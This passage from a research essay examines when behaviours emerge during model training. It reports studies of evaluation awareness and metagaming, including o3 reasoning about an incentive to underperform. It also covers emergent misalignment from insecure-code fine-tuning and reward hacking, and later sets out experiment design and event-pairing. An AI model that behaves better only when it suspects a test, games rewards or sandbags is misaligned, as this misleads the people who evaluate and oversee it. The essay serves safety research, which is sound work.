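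How quickly a network learns an ability under one recipe also matters in practice, because developers have a limited budget and usually stop training long before the network has learned everything it could. Users of the released model can't tell whether a missing ability was very slow to learn or impossible. In this sense, a bias in learning speed does affect which abilities the trained model has, but only for a run of that length. Speed still needs careful measurement, since noise from a high learning rate can make an ability look slow to develop when the network has nearly acquired it.

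### Dating evaluation awareness

Researchers have recently begun to track when behaviours that matter for safety appear during training. One of these is evaluation awareness, in which a model's reasoning mentions that it may be facing a test. If models behave better when they show this awareness, safety tests make them look safer than they are.

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave the same 444 harmful or adversarial prompts to checkpoints from every stage of training. A second model then judged whether the written reasoning mentioned that the prompt might be a test.

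| Stage | What the model learns from | Mentions of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text | About 1.2% of reasoning at the end |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | High throughout, falling slightly |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | Sharp drop |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that can be checked | Rise of about 50% on average |

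By most thresholds, evaluation awareness emerged during supervised fine-tuning. Bharadwaj and Kirk attribute this mainly to the data. They compared 6,735 safety prompts that occur in both middle stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers came from another model, and 21% of them mentioned a test. A model that learns to imitate these answers will pick up the habit at whatever stage developers introduce them, much as OLMo 2 became good at school mathematics when its developers added mathematics. The explanation is plausible, but training on the same answers without those remarks would test it directly.

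Their explanation for the drop in the next stage is less convincing. Preference optimisation makes the better answer of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The better answers mentioned a test 8% of the time and the worse ones only 1.6%, so one would expect evaluation awareness to rise. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that it fell because 8% is well below 21%, which is possible but untested.

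The rise during reinforcement learning is harder to explain, because the answers the model produced and learned from in that stage aren't public. But there is good evidence that this stage matters. OLMo 3.1 differs from OLMo 3 only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and its evaluation awareness is roughly twice as high.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a broader behaviour in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task from outside the scenario. They followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any training aimed at safety. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests this share stayed at zero, but metagaming overall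 increased on both kinds of test.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The increase did depend on incentives. In one version of a test, the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would prevent deployment.

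Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that large amounts of reinforcement learning might "convergently select for metagaming". This claim is about what training produces and how reliably. Two points support it: more recent runs at OpenAI showed a similar increase, and thinking about the grader could plausibly earn more reward. But a rise during training doesn't show that metagaming earned the reward, because it could be a by-product of some other habit that did.

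Between the end of this phase and the release of o3, the change in metagaming varied by test. It fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test about falsifying records, barely changed in a test with an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%), and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test that rewarded underperformance. The researchers warn that a fall may only mean that the model no longer writes such thoughts down.

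### Is emergent misalignment a late artefact?

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned one version of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code. They tested both versions on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a model as misaligned if the insecure-code version gave significantly worse completions than the secure-code version. Two models met this criterion with both random seeds, and three others met it with one.

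They then looked for the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Training took 40 steps:

| Model | Seed | Last step without misalignment | Share of steps | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 20% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 60% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 70% | 87% |
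| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 90% | 99% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by then. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment is an artefact of overtraining, which developers can avoid by stopping early. Their advice to stop early follows for these models, because in five of the seven cases at least one checkpoint had learned 90% or more of the task and showed no detectable misalignment.

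It is more doubtful that misalignment is a late artefact, because whether it came late depends on whether training is measured by steps or by task performance. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no misalignment until it had nearly mastered the task, but it reached that point after only a fifth of the steps. The measured time of emergence also depends on the test, since a larger set of prompts could make a smaller difference statistically significant at an earlier checkpoint.

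Even if misalignment did appear late, that wouldn't show that training disfavours it. In grokking, the solution that lasts is the one the network reaches long after fitting its training data, and Schreiber and Goldstein compare emergent misalignment to grokking. If misalignment persisted in much longer runs, this recipe would favour it, but 40 steps are too few to tell whether it would persist.

The timing also changed with the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. They attribute this to the overlap between medical harm and the test questions.

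Even with the same model and dataset, changing the seed sometimes changed whether a model learned its task before or after it started to become less truthful. The experiments with insecure code also measured how truthfully the models answered questions. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned the whole task before its truthfulness declined. With the other, the decline began after the model had learned about 6% of the task. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of the task learned before the decline ranged from 0% to 93%, depending on the seed.

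For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints weren't available, Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But if the number of steps stayed the same, the summed learning rate was also only 3% as large, so the lower rate may have postponed most of the misalignment rather than prevented it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that the speed of a change can be an artefact too. In its experiments, a small number of well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but most of the effect came from differences in response length between the datasets. The fast reversal therefore doesn't show that these models easily return to good behaviour. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between misalignment and realignment. They also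 found no reproducible internal transition that predicted when misalignment would begin.

### Dating reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to test whether this changed how often they reward hack. Because the datasets differed in size, they also tested intermediate checkpoints. Most of the change happened within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens, so they inferred that the extra data had little effect on the results. This inference is mostly sound because it only concerns how much data was enough under one recipe, and doesn't require early changes to be natural or permanent. The main risk is that a falling learning rate can also make a change level off early.

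*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier result by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in which models that discovered reward hacks on coding tasks went on to show misaligned behaviour elsewhere. This order is compatible with reward hacking causing the misalignment, but also with a third factor, such as longer reinforcement learning, causing both. The two also don't always occur together. In the o3 run, misaligned actions were common in some alignment tests, although successful reward hacking stayed very rare during training.

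Timing can also help to forecast reward hacking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Abahana and colleagues (2026), who looked at successive checkpoints from training on human feedback and identified steps where the reward rose while answer quality fell. They then predicted future cases from warning signs such as a loss of variety in the model's answers. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, their method ranked the first as riskier 82% of the time. Such forecasts don't require training to favour reward hacking in general, as long as the same warning signs keep preceding it under the training recipe in use.

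## Which experiments make timing informative?

Ordinary training runs can't show whether a behaviour that came early would also come early under other recipes. To find out, researchers have to change the recipe on purpose and rule out other explanations for what they see:

| Part of the experiment | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Several seeds per condition | The run was unusually lucky or unlucky |
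| Schedule, weight decay and data order varied separately | A different setting caused the shift |
| The same settings varied together | The shift needs one particular value of another setting |
| Times given on more than one clock | The shift comes from the choice of unit |
| Runs compared at equal loss as well as equal step | One run was further along in everything |
| Runs continued until the outcome is stable | The behaviour was late, not absent |
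| Twin runs, identical up to the intervention | The runs already differed before the change |
| Controls with random data | Any extra or missing data would have done the same |

### Twin runs and controls

When Truong and colleagues clamped the weight norm, they generated the random seed from all the settings except the intervention. Each clamped network therefore had an unclamped twin with the same starting weights and training pairs, and the two trained identically until the clamp began. Any later difference comes from the clamp, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Training the unclamped twin twice would show how much the rounding matters.

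Twins also reduce the number of runs needed. If emergence times vary between seeds with standard deviation s, and the times of two twins correlate at r, the difference between the twins has standard deviation

s · √(2(1 − r))

If, for example, s were 1,000 updates and r were .9, the difference between twins would vary by about 450 updates, compared with 1,400 for unrelated runs. An experiment without twins would need ten times as many pairs to be equally precise. But one pair of twins shows the effect for only one set of starting weights, so researchers still need several pairs, each with a different seed. Lee and colleagues did not run such pairs when they gave induction tokens extra weight.

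The length of the intervention matters too. Truong and colleagues describe a study by Rupa of image classifiers late in training, when the network's internal representations of images in the same class become nearly identical. Rupa rescaled the norm of those representations once, to 0.3 or 3 times its usual value. The norm soon recovered and the timing hardly changed, which Rupa took as evidence that the norm wasn't a cause. Truong and colleagues got the same result when they rescaled the weights once, but holding the norm high caused a large delay. When a brief intervention has no effect, the reason may only be that the network recovers quickly.

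Controls with random data, such as the random passages in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, are just as necessary when researchers reweight tokens. Giving some tokens extra weight makes the total gradient larger, so the control should give the same extra weight to random tokens.

### How many seeds, and which settings?

Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers, both among their ten largest models, so someone who trained just one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

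A few seeds are enough to estimate a typical emergence time, but not to show that networks reach a behaviour reliably. If a tenth of all seeds fail to produce the behaviour, the chance of seeing no failures in n seeds is 0.9^n, which is 73% for three seeds and 35% for ten. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 seeds.

Researchers should also vary the starting weights and the data order separately, instead of changing both with one seed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia runs that differ in only one of the two. It tracks which kinds of text contribute most and least to learning at each stage. These patterns were highly consistent when only the starting weights changed, and changing the data order may have made slightly more difference.

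Varying several settings in one study can show that an effect attributed to one setting comes from another. Truong and colleagues cite Manir and Rupa, who varied depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay in networks that learned modular addition. When their other settings matched, transformers and simpler networks had similar delays before grokking, with one delay 1.11 times the other. Comparing each architecture under its own usual settings could have made the effect of those settings look like an effect of architecture.

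Two learning-rate schedules, two values of weight decay and two data orders give eight combinations. Suppose a new schedule doubles an emergence time and a new data order halves it. If the effects are independent, using both should leave the time unchanged. Any large departure means the effect of the data order depends on the schedule, as it does when developers save their best data for the end.

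### When to stop and what to compare

Runs that end before a behaviour appears still contain information, because the behaviour's emergence time must be later than the end of the run. Leaving these runs out makes the behaviour seem to emerge earlier than it does. If seven of ten runs acquire a behaviour, researchers can't calculate the mean emergence time, but they can calculate the median, since the three missing times must be the latest.

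There is no general rule for when an outcome is stable. A reasonable test is to continue training well past the last change, for example by doubling the length of the run, and check that the behaviour persists. Researchers also have to choose a learning rate for this extra training. If it has already fallen to zero, the weights can't change, and the outcome only looks stable.

Comparing runs at equal loss needs similar care, because noise from a high learning rate raises the loss. Researchers can reduce this noise before comparing by branching off from each checkpoint and briefly lowering the rate.

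### Event-pairing

Biologists can't run most of these experiments, since they can't repeat the evolution of a species with one change. They also lack a common clock for different species. In the 1990s they developed event-pairing, which uses only the order of events within each species. They code each pair of events as 0 if the first comes before the second, 1 if they come at the same time, and 2 if the first comes after, then compare the codes between species.

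The method works even when development differs greatly. *Unraveling the origin of Cladocera by identifying heterochrony in the developmental sequences* (Fritsch, Bininda-Emonds and Richter, 2013) uses it to compare water fleas with related crustaceans, which pass through different numbers of stages. *Heterochrony revisited* (Smith, 2001) describes a comparison of 28 events in the development of the head in marsupials and placental mammals. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n events, so 28 events give 378 pairs. About 65% of the pairs had essentially the same code in all the animals, and 56 pairs, or 15%, separated the two groups.

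Event-pairing suits training runs for the same reason. Updates, tokens and summed learning rate all increase throughout a run, so if one capability comes before another on one of these clocks, it does so on all of them. The choice of clock therefore doesn't affect the codes, although it does affect comparisons of times between runs. The codes still depend on how researchers measure each capability and which thresholds they use.

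Here is an example with invented emergence times, in updates, and a checkpoint every 1,000 updates:

| | Run 1: reference | Run 2: half the learning rate | Run 3: arithmetic data first | Run 4: larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Plurals | 5,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Addition | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| **Code for induction and plurals** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
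| **Code for induction and addition** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Code for plurals and addition** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In run 2 everything takes twice as long, but the codes don't change. In run 3 the codes change for both pairs that include addition, which suggests that addition moved. Run 4 has a tie. Induction comes before plurals in all four runs, so this is the only pair whose order might be stable.

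The codes also handle missing capabilities better than a ranking does. If a run acquires induction but not addition, induction came first, however long addition would have taken. If it acquires neither, the pair has no code, whereas Liu and colleagues tied unlearned tasks for last place.

### Weaknesses of event-pairing

The main weakness is that the pairs depend on one another. Without ties, the three pairs formed by three events have eight possible combinations of codes, but the events can happen in only six orders. The other two combinations are circular. Jeffery, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues warn in *Optimising Heterochrony onto Phylogenetic Trees* that methods treating pairs as independent can reconstruct an ancestor in which A came before B, B before C, and C before A.

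Dependence between pairs also makes a single change look like many. Liu and colleagues' 91 tasks form 4,095 pairs, and moving one task from last place to first would change 90 of them. In Smith's data, a separate comparison of ranks found that 11 of the 28 events differed between marsupials and placental mammals. Of the 56 pairs that separated the groups, 55 included at least one of these 11 events. In training experiments, the amount of evidence therefore depends on the number of independent runs, not pairs.

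A changed code doesn't show which event moved either. In run 3, addition could have moved earlier, or the other two capabilities could have moved later. In *New methods for determining heterochronic change*, Jeffery, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues developed a search for the smallest set of moves that explains all the changed codes. The smallest set isn't always the true one, but with training runs we can check the actual times. In run 3, addition moved 6,000 updates earlier, and the others moved only 1,000 later.

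Ties usually come from sparse observations. *Heterochrony and developmental modularity of cranial osteogenesis in lipotyphlan mammals* makes this point about skull bones, which are unlikely to start forming at exactly the same moment. The tie in run 4 means only that both capabilities appeared between updates 2,000 and 3,000. More frequent checkpoints over that stretch would probably show which appeared first.

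The codes also ignore the size of a gap. A heterochrony plot, which *Temporal patterns of thyroid gland maturation and skin metamorphosis* uses for frogs, shows it by plotting the time of each event in one species against its time in another. Events with the same timing in both species fall on a diagonal line. For runs 1 and 2, the three capabilities would fall on a line twice as steep, and a capability that had shifted by itself would lie off that line.

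Different methods can also disagree about which events moved. *Evolution of developmental sequences in lepidosaurs*, a study of lizards and their relatives, found that only a few of the inferred shifts appeared under every method and family tree. A simpler comparison may be enough when there are only two sequences. Blomquist compared the growth of limb bones in humans and chimpanzees and found that analyzing pairs of events added little to a simple difference in ranks.

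Part of this uncertainty arises because biologists have to infer what the ancestor was like. According to *Heterochrony repolarized*, a study of salamanders, assuming a different ancestral state can reverse the interpretation of a shift. Researchers who train networks can observe the reference run directly.

Smith also explains why a high rank correlation between sequences is hard to interpret. Related species should share some of their order, so we learn little by showing that the correlation isn't zero. The same applies to the 45 correlations between Liu and colleagues' models, all of which were significantly above zero.

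### How much should a result change our minds?

Suppose we are comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, training reliably favours behaviour A in speed. Under the second, the learning-rate schedule decides when A appears. A result changes the odds between them by

P(result if training favours A) / P(result if the schedule decides)

All the probabilities that follow are invented. Suppose A appears early in one run, which has a probability of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second. The odds of the first hypothesis rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If we started at 50%, we should now be 60% confident that training favours A. The evidence is weak because A would probably have appeared early even under the second hypothesis.

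Now suppose that researchers train eight deliberately different runs, each with its own seed, schedule, weight decay and data order, and that A comes before its rival B in all eight. If this has a probability of 0.95 per run under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, the odds change by

(0.95/0.5)^8 ≈ 170

Starting from 50%, we should now be more than 99% confident.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent under either hypothesis. Reusing a schedule breaks this assumption. If all eight runs share one schedule and the schedule decides the order, the order will be the same in every run, so the chance that A comes first in all eight is 0.5. Under the first hypothesis the chance is 0.95^8, or 0.66, so the odds change by a factor of only 1.3. With two schedules, each used for four runs, the factor is 2.7.

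Shared starting weights, data or code can have a similar effect, and so can a test that detects A more easily than B. Publishing only the runs that agree also makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Although 170 is large, it compares only two explanations. If A comes first because the training text contains far more examples of it, A should also come first all eight times. Testing this requires some runs on text in which B is at least as common as A.

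### What would count against a preference?

With the same invented probabilities, if A comes first in seven of the eight runs rather than all eight, the odds change by a factor of about 9 instead of 170. If A comes first in six, the factor is about 0.5, so the result counts slightly against the claim that training reliably favours A.

Different claims also fail in different ways:

- A claim about speed fails if B comes first under several ordinary recipes, in most seeds and at all reasonable thresholds.
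- A claim about outcome fails if A comes first but B replaces it when training continues.
- A claim about reliability fails if some ordinary recipes, or more than a few seeds, never produce A in long runs.

Researchers should choose the recipes, measures and thresholds before they see the results. Otherwise they can dismiss any recipe that reverses the order by saying it isn't ordinary.

### What would it cost?

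The full experiment is practical for grokking. The main network in the clamping experiment had only about 88,000 weights, so it is feasible to train it hundreds of times.

For language models, a common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight and token. Assume that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Eight combinations of settings with ten seeds each make 80 runs:

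| Model | Tokens per run | One run | 80 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 300 billion | $35 | $2,800 |
| 410 million weights | 300 billion | $1,000 | $82,000 |
| 7 billion weights | 210 billion | $12,000 | $980,000 |
| 7 billion weights | 3.9 trillion | $230,000 | $18 million |

These figures leave out testing, storage and failed runs, and small models use chips less efficiently than assumed here. The first two rows match the smallest and largest models that van der Wal and colleagues trained with ten seeds, stopping at 410 million weights because of the cost. They also cite Madaan and colleagues (2024), who trained ten models of the size in the third row but didn't release the intermediate checkpoints. The last row corresponds to the main training phase of OLMo 2. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* examined influential passages for models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but retraining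 those models to test the passages' effect was too expensive.

Behaviours that appear early are much cheaper to study. Training a 7-billion-weight model on only 10 billion tokens would cost about $600 per run, or $47,000 for 80 runs, and induction heads should have time to form. The shortened runs should follow the first part of the full learning-rate schedule, because compressing the whole schedule into 10 billion tokens would change the training recipe. These runs would show how quickly the heads form, but not whether the model keeps them.

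For later behaviours, researchers could run the full experiment on small models and then train a few large ones. The best recipes to repeat at large scale are those that came closest to reversing the order in small models, because they are the most likely to disprove the claim.
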